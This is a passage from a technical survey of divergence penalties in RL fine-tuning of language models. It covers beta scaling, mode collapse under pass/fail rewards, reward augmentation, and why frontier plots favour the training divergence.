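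The first-order term vanishes because $u$ averages to 1 under the reference model, so near that model the strength of the penalty depends only on the product $\beta f''(1)$. The curvature $f''(1)$ is 1 for both KLs and for the alpha-divergences between them. It is $\tfrac12$ for the Jensen–Shannon generator in f-DPO, $\tfrac14$ for the usual, averaged definition of Jensen–Shannon divergence, and 2 for chi-squared written as $(u-1)^2$.

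Doubling $\beta$ for f-DPO's Jensen–Shannon penalty makes it as strong as the KL penalties when the fine-tuned model is close to the reference model. The table shows how much probability the worse output keeps in the two-output case, with and without this doubling.

| $\beta$ | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Jensen–Shannon at $\beta$ | Jensen–Shannon at $2\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47.5% | 47.5% | 45.0% | 47.5% |
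| 1 | 26.9% | 29.3% | 15.1% | 27.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.0045% | 4.75% | 0.0015% | 0.23% |

At $\beta=10$ the correction works almost perfectly. At $\beta=0.1$ it moves the Jensen–Shannon value from below both KL values to between them, but the three values still differ by factors of 20 to 50. The approximation requires reward differences that are small compared with $\beta$, and in fine-tuning they are usually much larger than $\beta$.

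The scale of the reward matters as much as $\beta$, because the equations depend only on the reward gap divided by $\beta$. A gap of 10 at $\beta=1$ gives the same values as the bottom row. Keeping the policy equally close to the reference policy requires a larger $\beta$ for a reward model whose scores differ by several points than for a pass/fail checker.

### Pass/fail rewards leave one family of policies

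GX-Chen and colleagues proved that, under either forward or reverse KL, outputs with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model. The extension to other f-divergences below is an original derivation from the optimality condition.

If two outputs to a prompt have the same reward, the condition requires $f'(u)$ to be the same for both. Since $f$ is strictly convex, $f'$ is strictly increasing, so the two ratios $u$ must be equal. Fine-tuning therefore multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, and their relative probability does not change.

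Now let the reward be 1 for every correct answer and 0 for every wrong one, as is common in mathematics and coding. All correct answers share one factor and all wrong answers share another. Once the total probability $s$ of a correct answer is known, both factors follow:

$$\pi(y)=s\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid\text{correct})+(1-s)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid\text{wrong}).$$

The function $f$ doesn't appear in this formula, so the divergence and $\beta$ affect the policy only through $s$. On a single prompt, sweeping $\beta$ under reverse KL, forward KL or Jensen–Shannon therefore produces the same policies at different values of $\beta$. Plots of success rate against any measure of diversity would coincide for all three.

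In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) recommends describing a run by its target success rate instead of by $\beta$, because the $\beta$ needed to reach a given rate depends heavily on the starting model. His formula for reverse KL gives the first column below, and the optimality condition gives the other two.

| Reference model's success rate | $\beta$ for 90% success, reverse KL | Forward KL | Jensen–Shannon |
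|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.228 | 0.113 | 0.455 |
| 50% | 0.455 | 0.225 | 0.741 |

The equivalence holds for one prompt at a time, but a training run uses one $\beta$ for all its prompts. Suppose half the prompts start at 50% success and half at 10%, and a developer picks $\beta$ under each divergence so that the easier prompts reach 90%. The harder prompts then reach 50% under reverse KL, 73% under Jensen–Shannon and 80% under forward KL. On each prompt, all three policies belong to the same family, but the divergence changes how far the policy moves on hard prompts relative to easy ones, so the three runs have different average rewards and average divergences.

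When rewards are graded, the divergences give different results within a single prompt. Under reverse KL, $\log u$ is linear in the reward, so an output whose reward is halfway between the best and the worst has a ratio $u$ equal to the geometric mean of the best and worst outputs' ratios. Under forward KL, $1/u$ is linear in the reward, so the middle output's ratio is the harmonic mean. If the best output's ratio is 2 and the worst's is 0.02 under every divergence, the middle output's ratio is highest under reverse KL, at 0.20, compared with 0.13 under Jensen–Shannon and 0.04 under forward KL.

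For pass/fail rewards, any measured difference in variety among the correct answers to one prompt must arise because the model cannot represent the optimum or because training did not reach it.

### Collapsed targets under either KL

In the conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue that common settings make the optimum itself concentrate on a single high-reward region under both reverse and forward KL, even though forward KL has a reputation for preserving variety. How much the optimum concentrates depends on $\beta$, the scale of the reward and the reference probabilities.

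One of their examples has two answers that the reference model finds equally likely, with rewards that differ by only 0.1. At $\beta=0.001$, a value they describe as common, the reverse KL optimum makes the better answer $e^{100}$ (about $10^{43}$) times as likely as the other. The forward KL formula gives the worse answer a probability of 0.5%. That is far higher than under reverse KL, but a user who asked the question ten times would still nearly always see only the better answer.

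*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) takes the opposite position to GX-Chen. It proves that the optimum under a reverse KL penalty gives every output some probability, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is correct, but it holds even if an output's probability is $10^{-43}$. The two papers use "collapse" in different senses, and only GX-Chen's concerns what a user would see.

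When answers differ in both reward and reference probability, $\beta$ can decide which one wins. In a simulation with 100 possible outputs, GX-Chen and colleagues set up two good regions. One had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of $-4.05$ per output under the reference model; the other had a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of $-5.95$. Under reverse KL the two are equally likely when

$$\beta=\frac{1.0-0.75}{-4.05-(-5.95)}\approx 0.132.$$

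Lowering $\beta$ below this value shifts the optimum from the common answer to the better one. The trained policies made this shift between $\beta=0.15$ and $\beta=0.10$, as the formula predicts.

The switching point also depends on the divergence. In a version with just two outputs and the same rewards and proportions, it is 0.13 for reverse KL, 0.17 for forward KL and 0.32 for f-DPO's Jensen–Shannon. At $\beta=0.15$, the model therefore favours the common answer under reverse KL and the rare one under forward KL. A reader who saw results only at that value might conclude that forward KL is better at finding good answers, although with a slightly smaller $\beta$ the model would also favour the rare answer under reverse KL.

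To test the equal-reward case on a language model, GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and gave any correctly formatted answer a reward of 1. They trained with reverse KL coefficients from 0.001 to 0.03 and several random seeds. In all but one run, the model ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the starting model already preferred. Checkpoints from runs with a forward KL penalty also produced less varied outputs than those from the modified method described below.

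This is more collapse than the theory predicts. The optimum keeps the 1s and 2s in their original proportion, so unless the starting model output 1 almost every time, a well-trained policy should still output 2 sometimes. A run that ends on 2 alone has increased the 2s relative to the 1s, which is not optimal at any value of $\beta$. The experiment therefore shows a failure of optimization as well as a poor target. Both answers earn the same reward and the penalty is tiny, so little corrects the policy once chance has shifted it towards one of them.

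### Changing the reward to spread the target

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards and leaves the divergence alone. In each batch, the algorithm finds the answers whose reward is above a threshold and picks the one that the reference model considers most likely as the anchor $z$. Every other good answer $y$ receives the reward

$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\big(\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big).$$

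MARA's bonus exactly cancels the answer's disadvantage in the reference model. In the earlier prompt, A has reward 0 and a reference probability of 0.60, while B and C have reward 1 and reference probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10. At $\beta=0.38$, the ordinary reverse KL optimum gives B three times the probability of C. MARA raises C's reward to 1.42, so the optimum gives B and C about 47% each.

The bonus comes from the reverse KL formula, and under forward KL it is too large in this example, giving C 61% and B 24%. GX-Chen and colleagues also describe a second version that replaces both the reward and the reference probability of each good answer with the anchor's. The two versions are equivalent under reverse KL, and by the forward KL formula, the second would make B and C equally likely under forward KL too.

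An entropy bonus is a cruder way to do the same thing, because it also flattens the probabilities of wrong answers, whereas MARA applies only above the threshold. GX-Chen and colleagues show that adding an entropy bonus with weight $\eta$ to a reverse KL penalty raises each reference probability to the power $\beta/(\beta+\eta)$. With $\eta=\beta$, an answer that was 15 times as likely as another with the same reward becomes about 4 times as likely.

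On the task with two integers, many MARA runs produced 1s and 2s almost equally often without losing reward. GX-Chen and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user prompts from the WildChat dataset, using a learned reward model. They tested it on different prompts with a second reward model. GRPO and RLOO in the table are standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. The last column counts answers that differ in substance.

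| Model | Training reward | Test reward | Semantic diversity | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 10.94 | 1.17 ± 0.08 | 0.220 | 4.01 ± 0.25 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 ± 0.10 | 0.193 | 3.96 ± 0.25 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 ± 0.10 | 0.192 | 3.88 ± 0.24 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 ± 0.10 | 0.186 | 4.14 ± 0.23 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 ± 0.11 | 0.193 | 4.62 ± 0.26 |

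The forward KL version of MARA leads RLOO by about two standard errors on both test reward and distinct answers. The reverse KL version's lead is within the noise, and neither version improves semantic diversity. The table has no model trained with forward KL alone, so we can't tell from it how much of the best result came from the divergence and how much from the changed rewards.

GX-Chen and colleagues also added MARA to REINVENT, a method for training models that propose drug molecules. Across two tasks and two reward thresholds, this increased the number of distinct high-reward molecules found by 4% to 12%. Results varied enough across five runs that some of these gains are uncertain, and broader measures of structural variety barely changed.

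### When the model cannot represent the target

With pass/fail rewards, reducing $\beta$ should not, in theory, reduce variety. Dymetman proves that as $\beta$ goes to zero, the reverse KL optimum approaches the filtered model, which is the reference model with every wrong answer removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up so that the correct answers keep their original proportions.

He argues that real training goes elsewhere because a language model may be unable to represent that distribution. To produce one correct answer every time, a model only has to learn which token comes next at each step. To match the filtered model it has to get the probabilities right at every branch, and for some simple rules no model that writes one token at a time can do so. Among the policies within reach, the objective compares any two by

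$$\big[s'-s\big]-\beta\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big],$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are their success rates. As $\beta$ shrinks, a small advantage in success outweighs any loss of variety. Dymetman calls the resulting collapse a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee.

Dymetman's illustration is small enough to compute exactly. Sequences have three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and are correct when the first and last tokens match, which makes 9 of the 27 correct. The reference model produces a correct sequence about 35% of the time. The policy chooses its third token by looking only at the second, so it can't in general make the third match the first. Dymetman trained the policy by gradient ascent at a range of $\beta$ values. For comparison, the filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0.

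| $\beta$ | Entropy | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 at 37%, the rest spread over many |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 at 63%, 111 at 20%, 222 at 14% |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 at 97% |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 at 99.6% |

The first stage of the collapse fits his explanation. A policy without access to the first token can always be correct by copying, which yields 000, 111 and 222. The other six correct sequences lose nearly all their probability.

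The second stage, from three sequences to one, has a different cause, which is that gradient ascent failed to find a better policy. A copying policy that spreads its probability over all three repeated sequences, in proportion to their reference probabilities, is as correct as one that always writes 000. Its KL from the reference model is lower, so it scores higher at every positive $\beta$, and this policy class can approximate it arbitrarily closely. Dymetman reports the same kind of failure in a larger policy class that does contain the filtered model. Training still collapsed at small $\beta$, and starting from a solution at moderate $\beta$ greatly reduced the problem.

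He concludes that a forward KL fit to the filtered model would avoid the collapse. In the toy problem, the best such fit has a success rate of 39%, barely above the reference model's 35%, so it preserves variety but loses nearly all of the improvement in correctness. Because forward KL is used here to fit a target and not as a penalty, the result is evidence about methods like f-DPG, not about f-DPO with forward KL.

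*ARMOR* (2026) suggests that language models may have a similar problem. It measures both KLs during reinforcement learning with a reverse KL penalty, and finds that raising $\beta$ reduces reverse KL sharply but forward KL much more slowly. *ARMOR* attributes this to policies dropping useful reasoning paths, which affects forward KL but has little effect on reverse KL. The exact optimum in the two-output case shows the opposite pattern, with forward KL falling from 4.3 to 0.12 as $\beta$ rises from 0.1 to 1, and reverse KL falling only from 0.69 to 0.11. A two-output example can't settle the matter, but a forward KL that stays high as $\beta$ rises is consistent with policies that are far from the optimum for their $\beta$.

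### Sweeping beta and steering it

*SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) reports an early sweep with a forward KL penalty. The method repeatedly samples 16 answers to each prompt from LLaMA-7B and fine-tunes the model on the one that a reward model scores highest. Its loss adds $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi)$ to the usual supervised loss. The paper measures collapse by how similar the wording is between pairs of answers.

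In experiments by Mukobi and colleagues, the model earned the highest reward with a coefficient of 0, but its answers were very similar to one another. With a coefficient of 0.35, reward was slightly lower and similarity stayed close to the original model's level. They then varied the coefficient from 0 to 0.5 with five random seeds. When they started from an instruction-tuned model instead of the raw one, a wider range of coefficients gave both high reward and varied answers.

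A coefficient of 0.35 in *SuperHF* differs in meaning from $\beta=0.35$ in the reward objective, because it weighs one KL against another and the loss contains no reward. If $\tilde p$ is the distribution of the selected answers, the exact minimum is the mixture $(\tilde p+\beta\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})/(1+\beta)$. At $\beta=0.35$, no probability can fall below 26% of its reference value. *SuperHF* applies the loss token by token, so this floor holds for each next token and not for whole answers, but it still strongly limits how far the model can move from the reference. In the two-output case, a forward KL penalty at $\beta=0.1$ lets the probability of the worse output fall to 9.5% of its reference value.

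Terms other than the KL penalty can also change diversity. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) keeps the reverse KL term and adds a bonus for unfamiliar text. A small network learns to predict the model's next internal state, and its prediction error becomes an extra reward whenever the policy chooses a token other than its most likely one. The paper's diversity measures include self-BLEU, which measures overlap in wording between sampled answers, so a lower score means more varied answers. These are its results for summarizing Reddit posts.

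| Model | Self-BLEU, supervised model | Standard PPO | With curiosity bonus | Reward, standard PPO | With curiosity bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.134 | 0.337 | 0.259 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.171 | 0.435 | 0.414 | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.165 | 0.400 | 0.311 | 1.14 | 1.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.175 | 0.316 | 0.246 | 3.33 | 3.49 |

All four models gained variety without losing reward, though the gain on Gemma-7B was small. So standard PPO at one setting had produced less variety than was possible at the same reward. The bonus recovered only part of the variety that fine-tuning had removed, and none of the summarizing models became as varied as its supervised starting point.

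Since $\beta$ has no fixed meaning, developers can instead choose how far the policy should move and let $\beta$ adjust. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of his course on post-training, describes the controller from the first work to fine-tune language models on human preferences, in 2019. After each update it compares the measured reverse KL, $K$, with a target $K^*$ and rescales $\beta$ according to the relative error $e$:

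$$\beta\leftarrow(1+0.1\,e)\,\beta,\qquad e=\frac{K}{K^*}-1,$$

where the controller limits $e$ to the range from $-0.2$ to $0.2$.

$\beta$ rises when the policy has moved further than planned and falls when it has moved less. The limits on $e$ allow $\beta$ to change by at most 2% per update, so a tenfold change takes more than 110 updates. With this adjustment, runs with different seeds end at about the same KL, which makes them easier to compare.

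The controller can fail when rewards are pass/fail. On a prompt where the reference model succeeds with probability $A$, Dymetman's formulas imply that the reverse KL of the optimal policy never exceeds $-\log A$, which is 0.69 for a success rate of 50% and 2.3 for 10%. If the target is above the average of these limits across prompts, no optimal policy can reach it. The controller then keeps reducing $\beta$, and the policy can raise its KL to the target only by distorting the proportions among correct answers, for instance by concentrating on a few of them.

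Comparing policies at equal KL also requires choosing which divergence to match, because policies that match on one can differ on another. At $\beta=0.1$ in the two-output case, the reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon policies both have a reverse KL of 0.69, but their forward KLs are 4.3 and 4.9, respectively. The reverse KL policy gives the worse output three times the probability that the Jensen–Shannon policy does.

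According to Lambert, developers have mostly returned to a small fixed $\beta$, such as the 0.05 in the open-source library open-instruct, and many recipes for training reasoning models have no KL term. He also reports that, for a model that carries out tasks in a computer terminal, his own group found that a small KL penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward. The final recipe set $\beta$ to zero.

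## Why the ranking depends on which divergence is plotted

A frontier plot of reward against a divergence favours models trained with a penalty on that divergence. For example, a model that maximises reward minus a reverse KL penalty has, by definition, the highest reward possible at its reverse KL, but not necessarily at its forward KL. In practice, the size of this advantage depends on how close training comes to the optimum.

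### The own-axis theorem

An exact optimum lies on the frontier if the plot uses its training divergence, as explained earlier. To make this precise, write $R(\pi)$ for a policy's average reward and $D(\pi)$ for its divergence from the reference model. If $\pi^*$ maximizes $R(\pi)-\beta D(\pi)$ for some positive $\beta$, then every other policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$R(\pi)\;\le\; R(\pi^*)-\beta\,\big[D(\pi^*)-D(\pi)\big].$$

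If $\pi$ has no more divergence than $\pi^*$, the bracket is zero or positive, and $\pi$ cannot have more reward than $\pi^*$. Similarly, a policy with at least as much reward as $\pi^*$ must have at least as much divergence.

Suppose two models have the same reward, and one is the exact optimum under reverse KL while the other is the exact optimum under forward KL. Whichever of these divergences is plotted, the model optimized under it must have the lower value or tie.

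The proof uses no property of the function $f$. It also holds for averages over many prompts. If the model can represent only some policies, the proof still holds as long as $\pi^*$ is the best of those and is compared only with others in that set. The plot must use both the reward and the divergence from the training objective, and training must find the optimum.

Divergences often tie in very small examples. With two outputs of different reward, the average reward determines the whole policy, so every divergence gives the same policy at the same reward. The same happens with pass/fail rewards on a single prompt, as the previous section showed. The smallest example in which divergences give different policies at the same reward has three outputs with three different rewards.

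Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, used the same kind of argument to find the best possible curve when the vertical axis is win rate, the chance that a policy's response beats one from the reference model. At each level of reverse KL, the policy with the highest win rate is given by the usual exponential formula, but with the reward's rank among the reference model's responses in place of its raw value. A model trained on raw reward scores can therefore fall below this curve, even if it has a reverse KL penalty and the horizontal axis is reverse KL.

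They also found that best-of-$n$ sampling nearly reaches the curve. This method draws $n$ responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Its win rate is $n/(n+1)$, less than one percentage point below the optimum at the same KL, although the method doesn't penalize KL. So the theorem rules out beating the optimum for a divergence when that divergence is plotted, but a method that ignores the divergence can come very close.

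### Three outputs, opposite rankings

Suppose a reference model gives each of three outputs a probability of one third, and their rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0. At $\beta=0.1$, the exact optima under the two KL penalties are as follows.

| Training divergence, $\beta=0.1$ | Reward | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.973 | 0.583 |
| Forward KL | 0.945 | 0.672 |

Forward KL is again the stronger penalty at this $\beta$ and earned less reward, which may be why it looks more diverse. The next table uses a separate $\beta$ for each divergence, set so that all the policies have a reward of 0.945. It includes Jensen–Shannon on the f-DPO scale, which is twice the usual one.

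| At reward 0.945 | Trained with reverse KL | Trained with Jensen–Shannon | Trained with forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta$ | 0.271 | 0.408 | 0.100 |
| Probability of the output with reward 1 | 58.3% | 63.0% | 73.8% |
| Probability of the output with reward 0.9 | 40.3% | 35.0% | 23.0% |
| Probability of the output with reward 0 | 1.5% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| Entropy | 0.743 | 0.736 | 0.672 |
| Reverse KL | **0.356** | 0.362 | 0.427 |
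| Jensen–Shannon | 0.218 | **0.215** | 0.233 |
| Forward KL | 0.794 | 0.711 | **0.641** |

In each of the last three rows, the policy trained with that row's divergence has the lowest value, shown in bold. At equal reward, the reverse KL policy has the highest entropy, so the diversity ranking is also reversed.

Forward KL keeps more probability on the worthless output, so the policy can reach the same reward only by moving probability from the second-best output to the best one. Keeping more of the bad output while making the two good ones less balanced is probably the opposite of what a developer means by diversity.

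A frontier plot would show the same reversal in units of reward. At a reverse KL of 0.427, training with the reverse KL penalty gives a reward of 0.961, compared with 0.945 for the forward KL penalty. At a forward KL of 0.641, the forward KL penalty still gives 0.945, but the reverse KL penalty gives only 0.936. Two studies could therefore correctly report opposite rankings if one plotted reward against reverse KL and the other plotted it against forward KL.

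Entropy may seem like a neutral way to settle the matter, but in this example it isn't. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* includes the identity

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=H(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big],$$

where $H$ is entropy. If the reference model is uniform over $n$ outputs, the last term is always $-\log n$, and reverse KL equals $\log n-H(\pi)$. The policy with the lowest reverse KL at a given reward is then also the one with the highest entropy. In the table, each entropy and the reverse KL below it add up to $\log 3$, or 1.099. Someone who replaced reverse KL with entropy to avoid favouring a training objective would have plotted reverse KL upside down.

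Real reference models are far from uniform, so the last term can change the ranking. If the reference probabilities are 47.5%, 47.5% and 5%, with the same rewards and both policies again at 0.945, forward KL has the higher entropy, at 0.743 compared with 0.738 for reverse KL. Reverse KL now gives the worthless output a low probability partly because the reference model rarely produces it. That probability is 1.0% under reverse KL and 1.3% under forward KL, while the maximum-entropy policy at the same reward would give it about 1.5%.

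### What f-DPG found when it measured all four divergences

Go and colleagues trained language models with several divergences and scored each finished model on all of them. Their f-DPG method fits a fixed target distribution $p$, so these divergences measure distance from the target rather than from the reference model. The own-axis rule then holds by definition, because the policy that minimizes a divergence from $p$ has the lowest value of that divergence among the policies the model can represent.

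The experiments used forward KL, reverse KL, Jensen–Shannon and total variation as training objectives on thirteen tasks, mostly starting from the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. The measurements included all four divergences from the target, the reverse KL from the original model, the alignment score (how well the outputs met the task's goal), entropy per token, and how noisy the training signal was. Eight of the tasks were word-inclusion tasks, which combined four words with two kinds of target.

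| Task | Starting model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Write positive text | GPT-2, 117M to 1.5B | Reverse KL training was far ahead on reverse KL but failed to reduce the other three; Jensen–Shannon was best overall |
| Include a given word | GPT-2, 117M | Forward KL training did worst, even on forward KL |
| Write biographies about science, half of them about women | GPT-2 trained on biographies | Reverse KL did best, with lower entropy; forward KL did worst |
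| Write about Muslims with more respect | GPT-2, 117M | Total variation had a noisy signal and converged poorly |
| Write summaries that name only people and things in the source | T5-small | Jensen–Shannon came closer to the target than forward KL |
| Write Python functions that compile | GPT-Neo, 125M | Jensen–Shannon came closer to the target than forward KL |

The sentiment task is the clearest example of a method scoring best on the divergence it was trained with. The reward was $\log\phi$, where $\phi$ is a classifier's probability that the text is positive. With $\beta=0.1$, the target multiplies each text's original probability by $\phi^{10}$, so a text that the classifier considers 50% likely to be positive gets about a thousandth of the weight of a clearly positive one. Training with reverse KL avoided such texts most strongly and had the highest alignment score. But it also moved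 furthest from the original model and produced the least varied text, with a self-BLEU of 0.70 against 0.62 to 0.65 for the other three. The reverse KL panel, viewed alone, makes it look like the best fit to the target.

On the word-inclusion tasks, models trained with forward KL ended with a higher forward KL than models trained with any of the other divergences. This breaks the rule that a method does best on the divergence it was trained with. The rule holds whenever training reaches its optimum, so an exception proves that training stopped short. For the same reason, a method's win on its own training divergence is little evidence that the method is better.

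Go and colleagues suspect the variance of the gradient. f-DPG gives each sampled text a pseudo-reward, which for forward KL is $p/\pi$. Beyond a constant, the Jensen–Shannon pseudo-reward is only $\log(1+p/\pi)$, and for total variation it is plus or minus a half. The original model writes "amazing" in about one text in 1,000, and "Wikileaks" in about one in 125,000. When the target allows only texts that contain the word, the formulas give these pseudo-rewards at the start of training:

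| Sampled text | Forward KL | Jensen–Shannon | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "Wikileaks", when that is the required word | 125,000 | 11.0 | 0.5 |
| Contains "amazing", when that is the required word | 1,000 | 6.2 | 0.5 |
| Lacks the required word | 0 | −0.7 | −0.5 |

At first, the word appears equally rarely under all the methods. In batches of 258 texts, the usual size in these experiments, 23% of batches include "amazing" and about one in 485 includes "Wikileaks". When the word appears, forward KL produces an enormous update based on one text. The average of these updates points in the right direction, but a training run of limited length may never get close to that average. Sampling from the target would avoid the problem, but *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), a later paper on training models to reason, calls this intractable.

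Go and colleagues ran two further tests of the explanation. In the first, they increased the batch size to 2,048 for the word "amazing", which reduced the variance, but forward KL training still did worse than the others. Variance is therefore a plausible cause, though this test does not show that it is the only one. In the second, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on film reviews and then trained it back towards the original GPT-2, a target that the model could represent exactly. Forward KL still made slow progress, and total variation even worsened. With reverse KL, the model lost much of its entropy early and then recovered it, which it could not do in the sentiment task. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the forward KL results, because the researchers chose the training settings to suit forward KL and used them for every method.

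The paper's summary figure plots alignment against entropy for four groups of tasks. Reverse KL has high alignment and low diversity, forward KL has low alignment and high diversity, and Jensen–Shannon is on the frontier in all four groups. The paper recommends Jensen–Shannon as a reasonable default. In the sentiment task, the methods kept the same order as the model grew to 1.5 billion parameters, which is still small by current standards.

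Forward KL's position in this figure is hard to interpret because some of its apparent diversity may come from incomplete training. In one set of word-inclusion experiments, 45% of its texts included the required word, against 66% for Jensen–Shannon and 60% for the other two divergences, although the results varied a lot. A model that has learned less of the task also stays closer to the original model, which already produced varied text. Longer training might move forward KL's point along the frontier, off it, or onto a better one. The figure doesn't show which would happen, because it includes only the final models.

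### KL as a common measure for different methods

Even when every method is plotted against the same divergence, equal values may not represent equal amounts of useful change. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which compared best-of-$n$ sampling with PPO. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard in place of human judgement, and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on comparisons it labelled. They then optimized GPT-3 policies against the proxies and measured how the gold score changed.

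With either method, the gold score rose at first and then fell as the policy began to exploit the proxy's errors. PPO used far more KL to reach the same point. Writing $d$ for the square root of reverse KL from the initial policy, the gold scores fitted

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{PPO}}=d\,(a'-b'\log d),$$

where $a$, $b$, $a'$ and $b'$ are positive constants fitted to the data. The curves have different shapes, so no fixed exchange rate converts one method's KL into the other's.

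Best-of-$n$ only selects among the initial policy's own responses, and its KL grows roughly with $\log n$, reaching only about 10 at $n=60{,}000$. PPO updates the policy from the previous step, and without a penalty its KL grows approximately with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting the proxy or gold reward, while small, targeted changes can alter its behaviour a lot. They conclude that KL works well for tracking one method but should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead, best-of-$n$ and PPO looked much more alike, although PPO eventually peaked at a higher gold score.

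Gao and colleagues also varied the strength of the reverse KL penalty in PPO. A penalty gave a higher proxy score at a given KL, as expected from the own-axis theorem, because the proxy score and reverse KL are the two quantities in the objective. But it did not measurably improve the gold score at a given KL, and its effect on the gold score was like that of stopping training early. They caution that the result may be sensitive to the training settings.

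Later work, such as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), also reports the degree of optimization in KL for both best-of-$n$ and PPO. Gao and colleagues calculated their best-of-$n$ values from the standard formula, $\log n-(n-1)/n$, but *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) explains that this formula gives only an upper bound on the true KL.

The formula can greatly overestimate the KL when there are few possible outputs. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) considers five outputs, of which the best has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the others are equally likely. If all five rewards differ, the true KL at $n=100$ is 1.41, while the formula gives 3.62. Gui and colleagues expect the formula to be almost exact for ordinary long responses, each of which is very improbable. Correcting any overestimate would move best-of-$n$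 to the left on the plot and make PPO look even less efficient.

Theory also suggests that the gap comes from PPO's training rather than an inherent advantage of best-of-$n$. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, in a simplified setting, best-of-$n$ approaches the exact optimum of KL-constrained reinforcement learning as responses get longer. If best-of-$n$ is close to that optimum, PPO's extra KL must come largely from changes that a better optimizer would not have made. A similar gap could appear between two penalties trained with the same algorithm, since changing $f$ changes the gradients and therefore the path of training.

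### Theory that scores each divergence by its own objective

The axis problem also affects theoretical comparisons. Wu and colleagues prove guarantees for algorithms that choose which responses to show people, learn from the preferences, and update the policy under any suitable f-divergence. They measure the quality of a policy by its sub-optimality gap,

$$J_f(\pi_f^*)-J_f(\pi),\qquad J_f(\pi)=R(\pi)-\tfrac{1}{\eta}D_f(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

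where $1/\eta$ plays the role of $\beta$ and $\pi_f^*$ is the optimum for that $f$. One of their algorithms has a gap that shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ after $T$ comparisons. For the other, the sum of the gaps over all $T$ rounds grows only with $\log T$.

Each guarantee covers only how quickly an algorithm approaches the optimum for its own divergence, so it can't show which optimum has more reward. In the three-output example at $\beta=0.1$, the reverse KL and forward KL policies both have a gap of exactly zero in their own objectives, but their rewards are 0.973 and 0.945. When each policy is evaluated on the other's objective, the gap is 0.196 for the reverse KL policy and 0.019 for the forward KL policy.

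Wu and colleagues compare divergences through a constant in their bound for the $\log T$ result. The constant measures how strongly the optimal policy reacts to errors in the estimated reward. Their definition simplifies to the largest value of $1/\big(u f''(u)\big)$, where $u$ is the factor by which an output's probability has changed.

| Penalty | $1/\big(u f''(u)\big)$ |
|---|---|
| Reverse KL | $1$ |
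| Forward KL | $u$ |
| Reverse KL plus forward KL | $u/(1+u)$ |
| Reverse KL plus chi-squared | $1/(1+2u)$ |
| Twice reverse KL | $1/2$ |

The two combined penalties have constants below 1, which Wu and colleagues present as a tighter guarantee than reverse KL offers. This is weak evidence for a new divergence, because doubling the ordinary reverse KL penalty also lowers the constant, as shown in the last row, which is not in their paper. Adding any convex term to $f$ strengthens the penalty, and a strongly penalized policy responds less to everything, including errors.

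Their simulations used ten possible actions and a linear reward with 25 dimensions. The combined penalties had smaller gaps than reverse KL, as expected from the constants. But at a common $\eta$, a stronger penalty alone would produce the same ordering, and the size of this effect can be estimated with the curvature argument from the previous section. Near the reference model, a given error in the reward causes a gap proportional to $1/f''(1)$. The gap there is half as large for reverse plus forward KL as for reverse KL alone, and a third as large for reverse KL plus chi-squared. Wu and colleagues mention that other theorists have studied a gap that does not include a divergence, which would be closer to what developers want to know, but they do not analyze it.

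### Comparisons that don't favour one axis

The simplest improvement is to match models on reward, as in the three-output example, and then compare them on another measure. This requires a separate sweep over $\beta$ for each divergence.

Rewards have to be matched accurately because, along an exact frontier, the slope of reward against the training divergence is $\beta$, so an error of $\delta$ in measured reward moves the matched divergence by about $\delta/\beta$. At $\beta=0.271$, an error of 0.01 moves the reverse KL by 0.037, about half the gap between the reverse KL and forward KL policies in the example. With a learned reward model, two methods can also have the same proxy score but different gold scores, as the results of Gao and colleagues show. Even after matching, someone has to choose what to compare, and the original bias returns if they choose reverse KL.

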